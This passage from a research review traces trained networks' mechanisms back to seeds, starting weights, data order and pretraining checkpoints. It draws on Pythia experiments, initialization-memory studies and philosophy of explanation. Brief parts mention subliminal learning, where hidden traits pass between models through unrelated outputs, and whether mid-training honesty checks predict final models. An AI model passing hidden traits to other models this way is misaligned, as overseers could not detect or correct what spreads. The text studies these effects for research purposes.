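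Yang and Park compare this failure to earlier work on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait, such as a favourite animal, from a teacher's apparently unrelated outputs. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that this can happen even when the two models have different starting points, which the earlier work had suggested was impossible. When a Pythia student learned from a copy of the same model, 97% of training runs produced a stronger preference than any control run, and the median increase among these was 35.3 percentage points. When the student and teacher differed in both starting weights and data order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Outputs can therefore carry hidden traits between models with different seeds, though weakly, and Yang and Park's result does not rule out that a different form of behaviour distillation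 would work.

The copying also has limits. When Yang and Park removed the teacher's term before fine-tuning, one recipient reached 0.20 and then fell back to 0.13, and the other reached only 0.10. Naturally good runs don't need the teacher's term. Something else about the bad runs, perhaps how their other layers use the representation, may make the copied map hard to keep.

The teacher's tier is also a weak predictor of how useful its representation will be. Yang and Park copied representations from 274 runs into the same bad run, and the recipient's score correlated at 0.70 with the teacher's own score under penalized fine-tuning. But the tiers are defined by the score under ordinary fine-tuning, and in a comparison with 29 teachers and three recipients, the gains did not rise with that score (r = −0.21). Yang and Park explain that the ordinary score also depends on how much fine-tuning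 reshapes the representation. This is plausible, but it means that the quality of the representation only partly determined the original ranking.

### The same transfer in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the copying in Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million weights, using the ten public seeds at each size. They invented 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries, and fine-tuned the models on text that stated which city each person lived in and which country each city was in. For 240 of the people, the text also stated which country they lived in. They tested the models on the countries of the other 160, which required combining two facts. Guessing would score 0.05. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models scored 0.21–0.32 at the smaller size and 0.30–0.54 at the larger.

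The table shows the results of copying from deep layers into weak seeds. The ranges for the larger model cover two layers and three strengths of the distillation term. Those in the last column also cover two teachers.

| Recipient | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pulled towards its own representation | Pulled towards a strong seed's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, layer 10 of 12 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 410M, first recipient, layers 20 and 22 of 24 | 0.28 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.47–0.56 |
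| 410M, second recipient, layers 20 and 22 of 24 | 0.37 | 0.31–0.37 | 0.48–0.55 |

At the larger size, every run with a teacher beat every control run in 22 of the 24 comparisons at these depths. Copying from layer 2 of the smaller model or layer 16 of the larger one added little beyond the control. An earlier trial at layers 8 and 12 of the larger model had failed, so Yang and Park found the right depth partly by searching. Still, the gains were too consistent across settings to be explained by a lucky choice of depth. Behaviour distillation again did little, even though the models trained this way agreed with the teacher on 92–96% of next tokens.

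One of the two teachers at the larger size scored only 0.30 under ordinary fine-tuning, about the same as the first recipient. Yang and Park had chosen it for its high score under penalized fine-tuning. Both teachers raised the first recipient to at least 0.47. As with the cities, a representation can help another network even when the network it came from does badly after ordinary fine-tuning.

The larger recipients may not have been typical runs. The ten seeds at this size include the two with sudden jumps in loss that van der Wal and colleagues reported, and Yang and Park do not identify their recipients by number. If they used those two, the experiment partly repaired damaged networks, which would be a useful result but weaker evidence about ordinary differences between seeds. The result at the smaller size avoids this problem because no seed there was a clear outlier.

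The ten Pythia seeds also vary starting weights and data order together. Van der Wal and colleagues have released three more runs at 160 million weights that keep the original starting weights and change only the data order. Fine-tuning these runs on the invented people would take little compute and would be a first step towards separating the effects of starting weights and data order in a language model.

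### What formed the representation

The representation does best on the third of the four tests for a better explanation than the seed, because changing it by hand changes the outcome. But Yang and Park copied the whole representation at once and could not say which property matters. Their record of the layer-5 representation holds 256 numbers for each of 5,175 cities, or about 1.3 million in total. That is far more detail than a useful explanation needs, as is a full list of starting weights. The short summaries they tried hardly predicted the scores.

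The researchers also measured generalization and inferred the mechanism from the geometry of the representation. A good run and a bad run might calculate angles by the same algorithm, one from an accurate joint map and the other from a distorted one, or they might use different algorithms. To find out which, a researcher would have to work out how the later layers turn four cities into an angle, as others have done for modular addition.

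The largest gap concerns how the representation developed during pretraining. Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 runs from the checkpoint where each first reached the same loss on held-out text. The scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, and they correlated at 0.84 with the scores from the end of pretraining, so the ranking was largely set by the time the runs reached that loss. But they reached it between steps 230,000 and 656,000, so even the earliest of these checkpoints came about a third of the way through pretraining. The ranking could have been decided at almost any time before that.

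Some evidence suggests that it happened much earlier. Yang and Park's plots show different maps early in pretraining, and the differences persist. In a network trained only on angles, Park found that the representation was essentially fixed after about 15% of training, which would be around step 98,000 here. Neither result is conclusive, because a map's visible shape could be fixed long before the property that helps with fine-tuning.

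Fine-tuning the same runs from checkpoints at steps 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 would show when the ranking first appears. A branching experiment could then narrow down when a single run's score becomes fixed. Training 20 copies from each of four checkpoints would take 80 partial pretraining runs, fewer than the 278 full runs Yang and Park have already done.

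## How far a finished mechanism can be traced back

Yang and Park traced the differences between their networks back to the representations at the end of pretraining, but no further. Tracing them back to the starting weights can fail for three reasons. Training may erase the difference between two starting points, so that both lead to the same mechanism. The outcome may depend on details too fine to summarize, as in the image classifiers that ended up different after a change to a single weight. Or it may depend on a combination, such as these starting weights with this data order, whose effects can't be separated.

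When a mechanism depends on a combination of factors, studying each factor alone can miss the cause. For example, suppose a network learns mechanism A when starting weights 1 are combined with data order 1, or weights 2 with order 2, and learns mechanism B in the other two cases. The weights and the order together predict the mechanism every time, but if the four combinations are equally likely, knowing only the weights or only the order predicts it no better than chance.

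Experiments can distinguish three cases. If training erases the differences between starting weights, runs from many seeds learn the same mechanism. If the mechanism depends on very fine details, runs learn different mechanisms, and a tiny change to the starting weights changes the mechanism about as often as a new seed does. If the mechanism depends on the combination of starting weights and data order, each pairing still produces the same mechanism after tiny changes, but neither the weights nor the data order alone predicts which one.

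### How training can erase its starting point

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, studied erasure for one property of the starting weights, their scale. They trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on photographs in ten classes. The starting weights came in 25 sizes, from a tenth of a standard scale to two and a half times that scale. For each recipe, they calculated the initialization memory:

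highest average test accuracy at any scale − lowest average test accuracy at any scale

Each average covers ten seeds. A memory of zero means that the scale of the starting weights makes no difference to the final accuracy.

The memory was 26.5 percentage points with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which takes gradient steps without rescaling them), a low learning rate of 0.001 and 128 examples per step. Test accuracy was about 85% at the smallest scale and 59% at the largest, although all these networks classified at least 99.5% of their training images correctly. The memory was only 4.3 points with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the gradient for each weight, and 0.0 with a standard tuned recipe that combines SGD at a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum (carrying over part of the previous steps), weight decay and random image alterations. Das and colleagues tested that recipe only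 at the smallest and largest scales, so they could have missed a difference at scales in between.

A network with just two weights, u and v, shows why small steps preserve the starting point. Its output for an input x is uvx, so any u and v with the right product give the right answers. A gradient step subtracts ηgv from u and ηgu from v, where η is the learning rate and g depends on the error. Squaring the new weights and subtracting gives

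new u² − new v² = (u² − v²)(1 − η²g²).

If η is tiny, η² is negligible, and u² − v² barely changes during training. Suppose the right product is 1. A network that starts with both weights at 0.5 ends with both at 1, but one that starts at 3 and 1 ends at about 2.85 and 0.35. The two networks give the same answers, but their final weights still show which start each came from.

Larger steps, weight decay and rescaled gradients all break this conservation, but at different rates. Das and colleagues measure each effect by adding it up over the steps of training:

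T_SGD = (1/B) Σ η²

T_L2 = λ Σ η

T_adapt = Σ η

B is the number of examples per step, and λ is the strength of an added penalty on large weights. The first sum contains η² because of the equation above, and 1/B because small batches have noisier gradients. This noise keeps g² above zero even when the network fits the data well on average. The second sum describes how the penalty shrinks the weights directly. The third applies to optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the gradients of u and v separately, so the terms in η no longer cancel.

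These sums measure accumulated regularization, the total pressure on the weights beyond what fitting the data requires. The table gives some of the paper's values for SGD. These values don't account for the gradual decrease in the learning rate during most of the runs.

| Learning rate | Examples per step | Other settings | Accumulated regularization | Memory (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 128 | 300 epochs | T_SGD = 0.0007 | 26.5 |
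| 0.001 | 128 | 5,000 epochs | T_SGD = 0.012 | about 26 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 300 epochs | T_SGD = 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 300 epochs, λ = 0.001 | T_L2 = 0.94 | 17.4 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 300 epochs, λ = 0.005 | T_L2 = 4.7 | below 1 |

Training for almost 17 times as long therefore made almost no difference at the low learning rate, while a stronger penalty removed nearly all the memory within 300 epochs. Similarly, in the two-weight network, a penalty leaves a fraction e^(−2T_L2) of u² − v², which is 15% when T_L2 is 0.94 and less than 0.01% when it is 4.7. Values of different sums aren't interchangeable, since 4.7 left far more memory in one case than in the other. Das and colleagues offer the formulas to organize their results, not as a theorem about real image classifiers.

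### Scale and the random draw

Das and colleagues varied the scale of the starting weights and averaged over the seeds before comparing scales. Each seed gives a different random draw at the same scale, so their result of 0.0 doesn't show that all seeds lead to the same network.

In He and colleagues' growth equations for modular addition, halving all the starting weights slows learning but doesn't change which frequency dominates a neuron, while drawing new random weights often does. Training could therefore erase every effect of the initial scale on the outcome even if the draw still determined which frequency dominated each neuron.

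Test accuracy is also a poor indicator of which mechanism a network has learned. To find out whether a training recipe erases the effect of the initial weights on the mechanism, researchers would have to label the mechanisms of many networks at one scale. They would then check whether networks with the same initial weights but different data orders have more similar mechanisms than networks with different initial weights.

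### Traces that survive

Some effects of the random initial weights do last. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave untrained transformers thousands of random sequences and recorded which token each network ranked as most likely to come next. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, an unbiased network would rank each token first about 0.002% of the time. But in a network with 1.2 billion weights, one token came first for 6.35% of the longest sequences with seed 42, and a different token came first for 10.2% with seed 43. The effect was much weaker in a small network with a different design, LLaMA-2, where the token most often ranked first came first less than 0.1% of the time.

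The preference comes from non-linear functions that treat positive and negative numbers differently, such as ReLU, which never gives a negative output. The outputs for unrelated inputs therefore have a common part, which the next set of random weights turns into a shared direction. Li and colleagues measured this overlap by cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. In a simplified network, the expected similarity between the outputs for two random inputs is 1/π, or about 0.32, after one layer.

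Attention then strengthens the effect. An untrained attention head roughly averages the tokens it has seen, so their individual differences partly cancel while the common part remains. After averaging T tokens, the expected similarity in the simplified network is

T / (T + π − 1),

which is already 0.98 for 128 tokens. The final layer scores each token by how well its own list of weights lines up with the result, so the tokens closest to the shared direction come first again and again. The starting weights set that direction, which is why each seed has its own favourites.

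Li and colleagues report that these biases persist through training. Their method, SeedPrint, uses them to tell apart models that differ only in their starting weights, even after extensive training. This is consistent with the results on image classifiers, since a training recipe can remove the effect of scale on accuracy and still leave a recognizable trace of the starting weights.

A trace of the initial weights can also survive training without influencing the mechanism. In *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*, Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020) set some of the starting weights between two layers of 512 neurons to zero, so that the remaining weights formed the letter "a" when the weight table was viewed as a picture. After 1,000 epochs of training to recognize handwritten symbols, the letter was still clearly visible. Networks reached about the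 same loss whichever shape was used, or with none.

Someone inspecting that trained network could correctly infer that its initial weights contained an "a", but this would not tell them how it recognizes symbols. The token preferences might be equally irrelevant to what a language model computes. Showing that they matter would require an intervention, such as changing them before training and checking whether the trained model uses a different mechanism.

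### Explanations that leave out the start

Some outcomes depend so little on the starting point that a good explanation needn't mention it. *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives the example of a cup of coffee that is at 70 degrees Fahrenheit because it has been in a 70-degree office for hours. Its temperature when poured makes no difference.

The philosopher Elliott Sober called this an equilibrium explanation. His example in *Equilibrium explanation* (1983) was the statistician R. A. Fisher's account of why there are about as many men as women. If one sex becomes rarer, its members have more children on average, because every child has one parent of each sex. Parents who tend to have children of the rarer sex then have more grandchildren, so that tendency spreads until the numbers are nearly equal again. The population would have reached nearly equal numbers from almost any earlier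 ratio.

Sober concluded that such explanations aren't causal, since they leave out which earlier state led to the present one. In reply, Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, uses proportionality to argue that the exact ratio in the year 1000 is too specific to be the cause. He says the cause is instead the less specific fact that the population was never all male or all female. This disagreement matters little for tracing a neural network back, because on both views the exact starting state adds nothing to the explanation.

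Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* describes Sober's distinction between a global equilibrium, which a system reaches from any starting point, and a local equilibrium, which it reaches only from some range of starting points. The more local the equilibrium, the more an explanation must specify about where the system started.

Both kinds seem to occur in He and colleagues' network for addition modulo 23. It uses all 11 frequencies in almost every run, so the recipe is enough to explain their presence. The frequency a given neuron carries depends on the strengths and alignments in its starting weights, so an explanation of that frequency has to include them. Even nearly global equilibria have exceptions. A population without males can't recover, and neither can Memana's rare neurons that stop responding to any input.

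An equilibrium explanation also works only if the system has had time to settle. Five minutes after the coffee is poured, its temperature still depends on how hot it was at the start. Similarly, Das and colleagues' networks at the low learning rate still depended on where they started after 5,000 epochs, and some of Qin and colleagues' runs were still switching between two rules after 300,000 steps.

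Earlier research gave a statistical reason to pay little attention to the course of training. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard and colleagues compared two probabilities for each function a network could end up computing. The first is the probability that training arrives at the function. The second is the probability that a network with random, untrained weights computes the function, given that it gets every training example right. The two were closely correlated, so Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD is not the main source of networks' preference for simple functions that generalize well.

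This result concerns how often each function appears over many runs. It could help estimate base rates, but it doesn't show that a particular run's starting weights don't matter, since each set of starting weights might still lead reliably to its own function. Das and colleagues also found that networks with large starting weights generalized badly when the training recipe preserved the influence of the initial scale. When the recipe erased that influence, networks generalized well at every scale tested. They argue that the useful preference for simple functions comes mostly from regularization during training.

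### How similar language models from different seeds are

The Pythia models offer some support for the view that the start matters little. Apart from the two runs with sudden jumps in loss, van der Wal and colleagues found that models of the same size were similarly accurate whatever their seed. They also trained simple classifiers to read seven kinds of information, such as parts of speech and the topic of a text, from the models' internal states. The classifiers' accuracy rose along similar curves across seeds.

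Trott found a similar regularity in attention to the preceding token. In each model, he picked the head that attended most to that token and measured how strongly it did so at 16 checkpoints. The resulting curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Any two curves that stay low and then rise at about the same time will be highly correlated, so these figures are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem. However, the rise came near step 1,000 in every seed, even though the head could be in a different layer. Trott did not test what these heads contribute to the models' predictions.

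The models' individual answers were less alike. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's answers to multiple-choice questions with those of the original seed, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, dropped to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there. If there are four options and chance agreement is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time.

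Agreement between seeds fell, whereas it should have risen if training were steadily erasing their differences. This is possibly because models near step 1,000 still rely largely on how common each word is, which they all learn from similar text, and diverge later. The lower agreement doesn't prove that the models use different mechanisms. Nor does it prove that the starting weights are responsible, since these seeds also changed the data order.

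### High and low path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, the circuits (groups of components that carry out one job) that a network learns early vary between runs, persist to the end of training and influence what it learns later. When it is low, different runs produce similar models, and better circuits often replace the early ones.

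There is a plausible reason why early circuits might last. Once a network can do part of its task, that part no longer adds much to the loss, so the gradient does little to develop other ways of doing it. An early circuit can therefore prevent a rival from developing, even if the rival would have been better. The main counterargument is that sudden late changes like grokking can erase earlier circuits. In one example, two runs have different circuits for most of training, and then both learn a third circuit that destroys the other two. A researcher who examined only the middle of those runs would see a difference that seems lasting but later disappears.

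Hebbar and Hubinger raise the issue because of AI safety. If path dependence is high, the result of an honesty check done halfway through training may still hold for the finished model, but small differences between laboratories' training recipes could also produce models that behave very differently. They don't take a position on how path-dependent training is.

They also separate two questions that the term "path dependence" covers: how well the middle of a run predicts its end, and how well one run predicts another. They leave open whether the two answers are related. A mechanism is easiest to trace back when runs end differently but the middle of each run predicts its end. If runs end alike, there is no difference to trace. If they end differently and the middle doesn't predict the end, the cause probably lies late in training, and studying the starting weights would be a waste of effort.

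Path dependence probably varies with the training recipe, as one commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* argued. The experiments on initial scale support this, since the same architecture and data gave a memory of 26.5 points with one recipe and 0.0 with another. A researcher can therefore change the recipe to make the starting point matter less.

Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence of low path dependence than it seems, because random seeds cover only ordinary starting points. In Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks, for example, all 100 seeds reached the same solution when one layer's starting weights were enlarged, but the solution depended on which layer it was. Someone who saw only one such set of runs might wrongly conclude that the starting weights don't matter.

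### Reasoning backward from a mechanism

Even if a feature of the starting weights helps predict which mechanism a network will learn, it can be badly wrong to conclude that a network with that mechanism started with the feature.

Imagine that the feature is present in 10% of starting points, and that mechanism A develops in 60% of those runs but only 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 runs, the numbers would be:

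| | Mechanism A | Another mechanism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Feature absent | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The feature predicts A well, raising its probability from the base rate of 15% to 60%. But only 60 of the 150 networks with A (40%) had the feature, so if we know only that a finished network uses A, the best guess is that it started without the feature.

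Inferring from a network's mechanism whether it started with the feature also requires knowing how common the feature was at initialization. If another laboratory initialized its networks so that half had the feature, and nothing else changed, 86% of its networks with mechanism A would have started with the feature. If mechanism A never developed without the feature, its presence would prove that the network had started with the feature, even if only 5% of runs with the feature developed mechanism A.

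If someone saved the starting weights, a researcher can check them for the feature. But finding it doesn't prove that it caused the network to develop A in that run. At the rate for runs without the feature, about 10 of the 60 would have developed A anyway. If the feature never prevents A, and the runs with and without it are otherwise comparable, only about 50 of the 150 networks with A, or one third, developed A because of the feature.

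One way to test whether a feature of a network's starting weights led to its final mechanism is to remove the feature and train the network again. If the outcome is also sensitive to tiny changes, a single rerun is weak evidence, because any other small edit might also have changed the mechanism. The researcher would need to compare many reruns with the feature removed to as many with an unrelated change of the same size.

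### Where an explanation can stop

Tracing a finished mechanism back to an intermediate state, such as a representation that has formed by step 4,000, may explain it better than tracing it back to the starting weights. This works if runs that reach that state tend to learn the same mechanism regardless of how they reached it, and if changing the state changes which mechanism the network learns. The state also has to differ from the mechanism. Otherwise, finding it shows only when the network learned the mechanism, not why.

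How far back to trace a mechanism also depends on the question. Pendergraft retells the philosopher Larry Wright's example of a house that burned down after a candle fell on a curtain. If the candle had fallen before without starting a fire, because the curtain was treated with fire retardant, a detailed history of the candle's fall doesn't help much. Knowing that a recent cleaning had worn the retardant away is more informative. Similarly, an explanation of why one run learned a different rule from another should identify something that differed between them. If both runs started from the same weights and separated after step 1,000, those weights can't explain the difference.

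A critic could say that stopping halfway only postpones the question. If a representation at step 4,000 explains the mechanism, what explains the representation?

Skow's distinction between two levels of reasons helps to answer how far back an explanation must go. A match lit because someone struck it, and the presence of oxygen is a reason why striking it had that effect. Someone who cites only the striking should be able to explain why it lit the match, but doesn't have to explain why the person wanted a fire. Similarly, someone who explains a mechanism by citing a representation at step 4,000 should explain how the representation leads to the mechanism, as the growth equations do for frequencies in modular addition. Where the representation came from is a question about a different event. Going back to the starting weights doesn't end such questions either, because one can still ask why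 the run had those weights, and the only answer is that it used a particular random seed.

Looking further back may also reveal nothing more informative. If half of the copies trained from step 0 learn one rule and half learn the other, the starting weights don't favour either, so the difference comes from the data order or other noise between step 0 and step 4,000. Researchers can look there for a cause they can describe, such as an early run of sentences that favour one rule. But if tiny, unrelated changes can change the outcome just as easily, the state at step 4,000 is the earliest useful explanation.

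If nearly all the copies trained from step 0 develop the same mechanism, while other seeds lead to a different one, then the starting weights largely determined the outcome. An explanation that begins at step 4,000 may still be correct and useful, but it leaves out the difference in starting weights that led the runs to different mechanisms.
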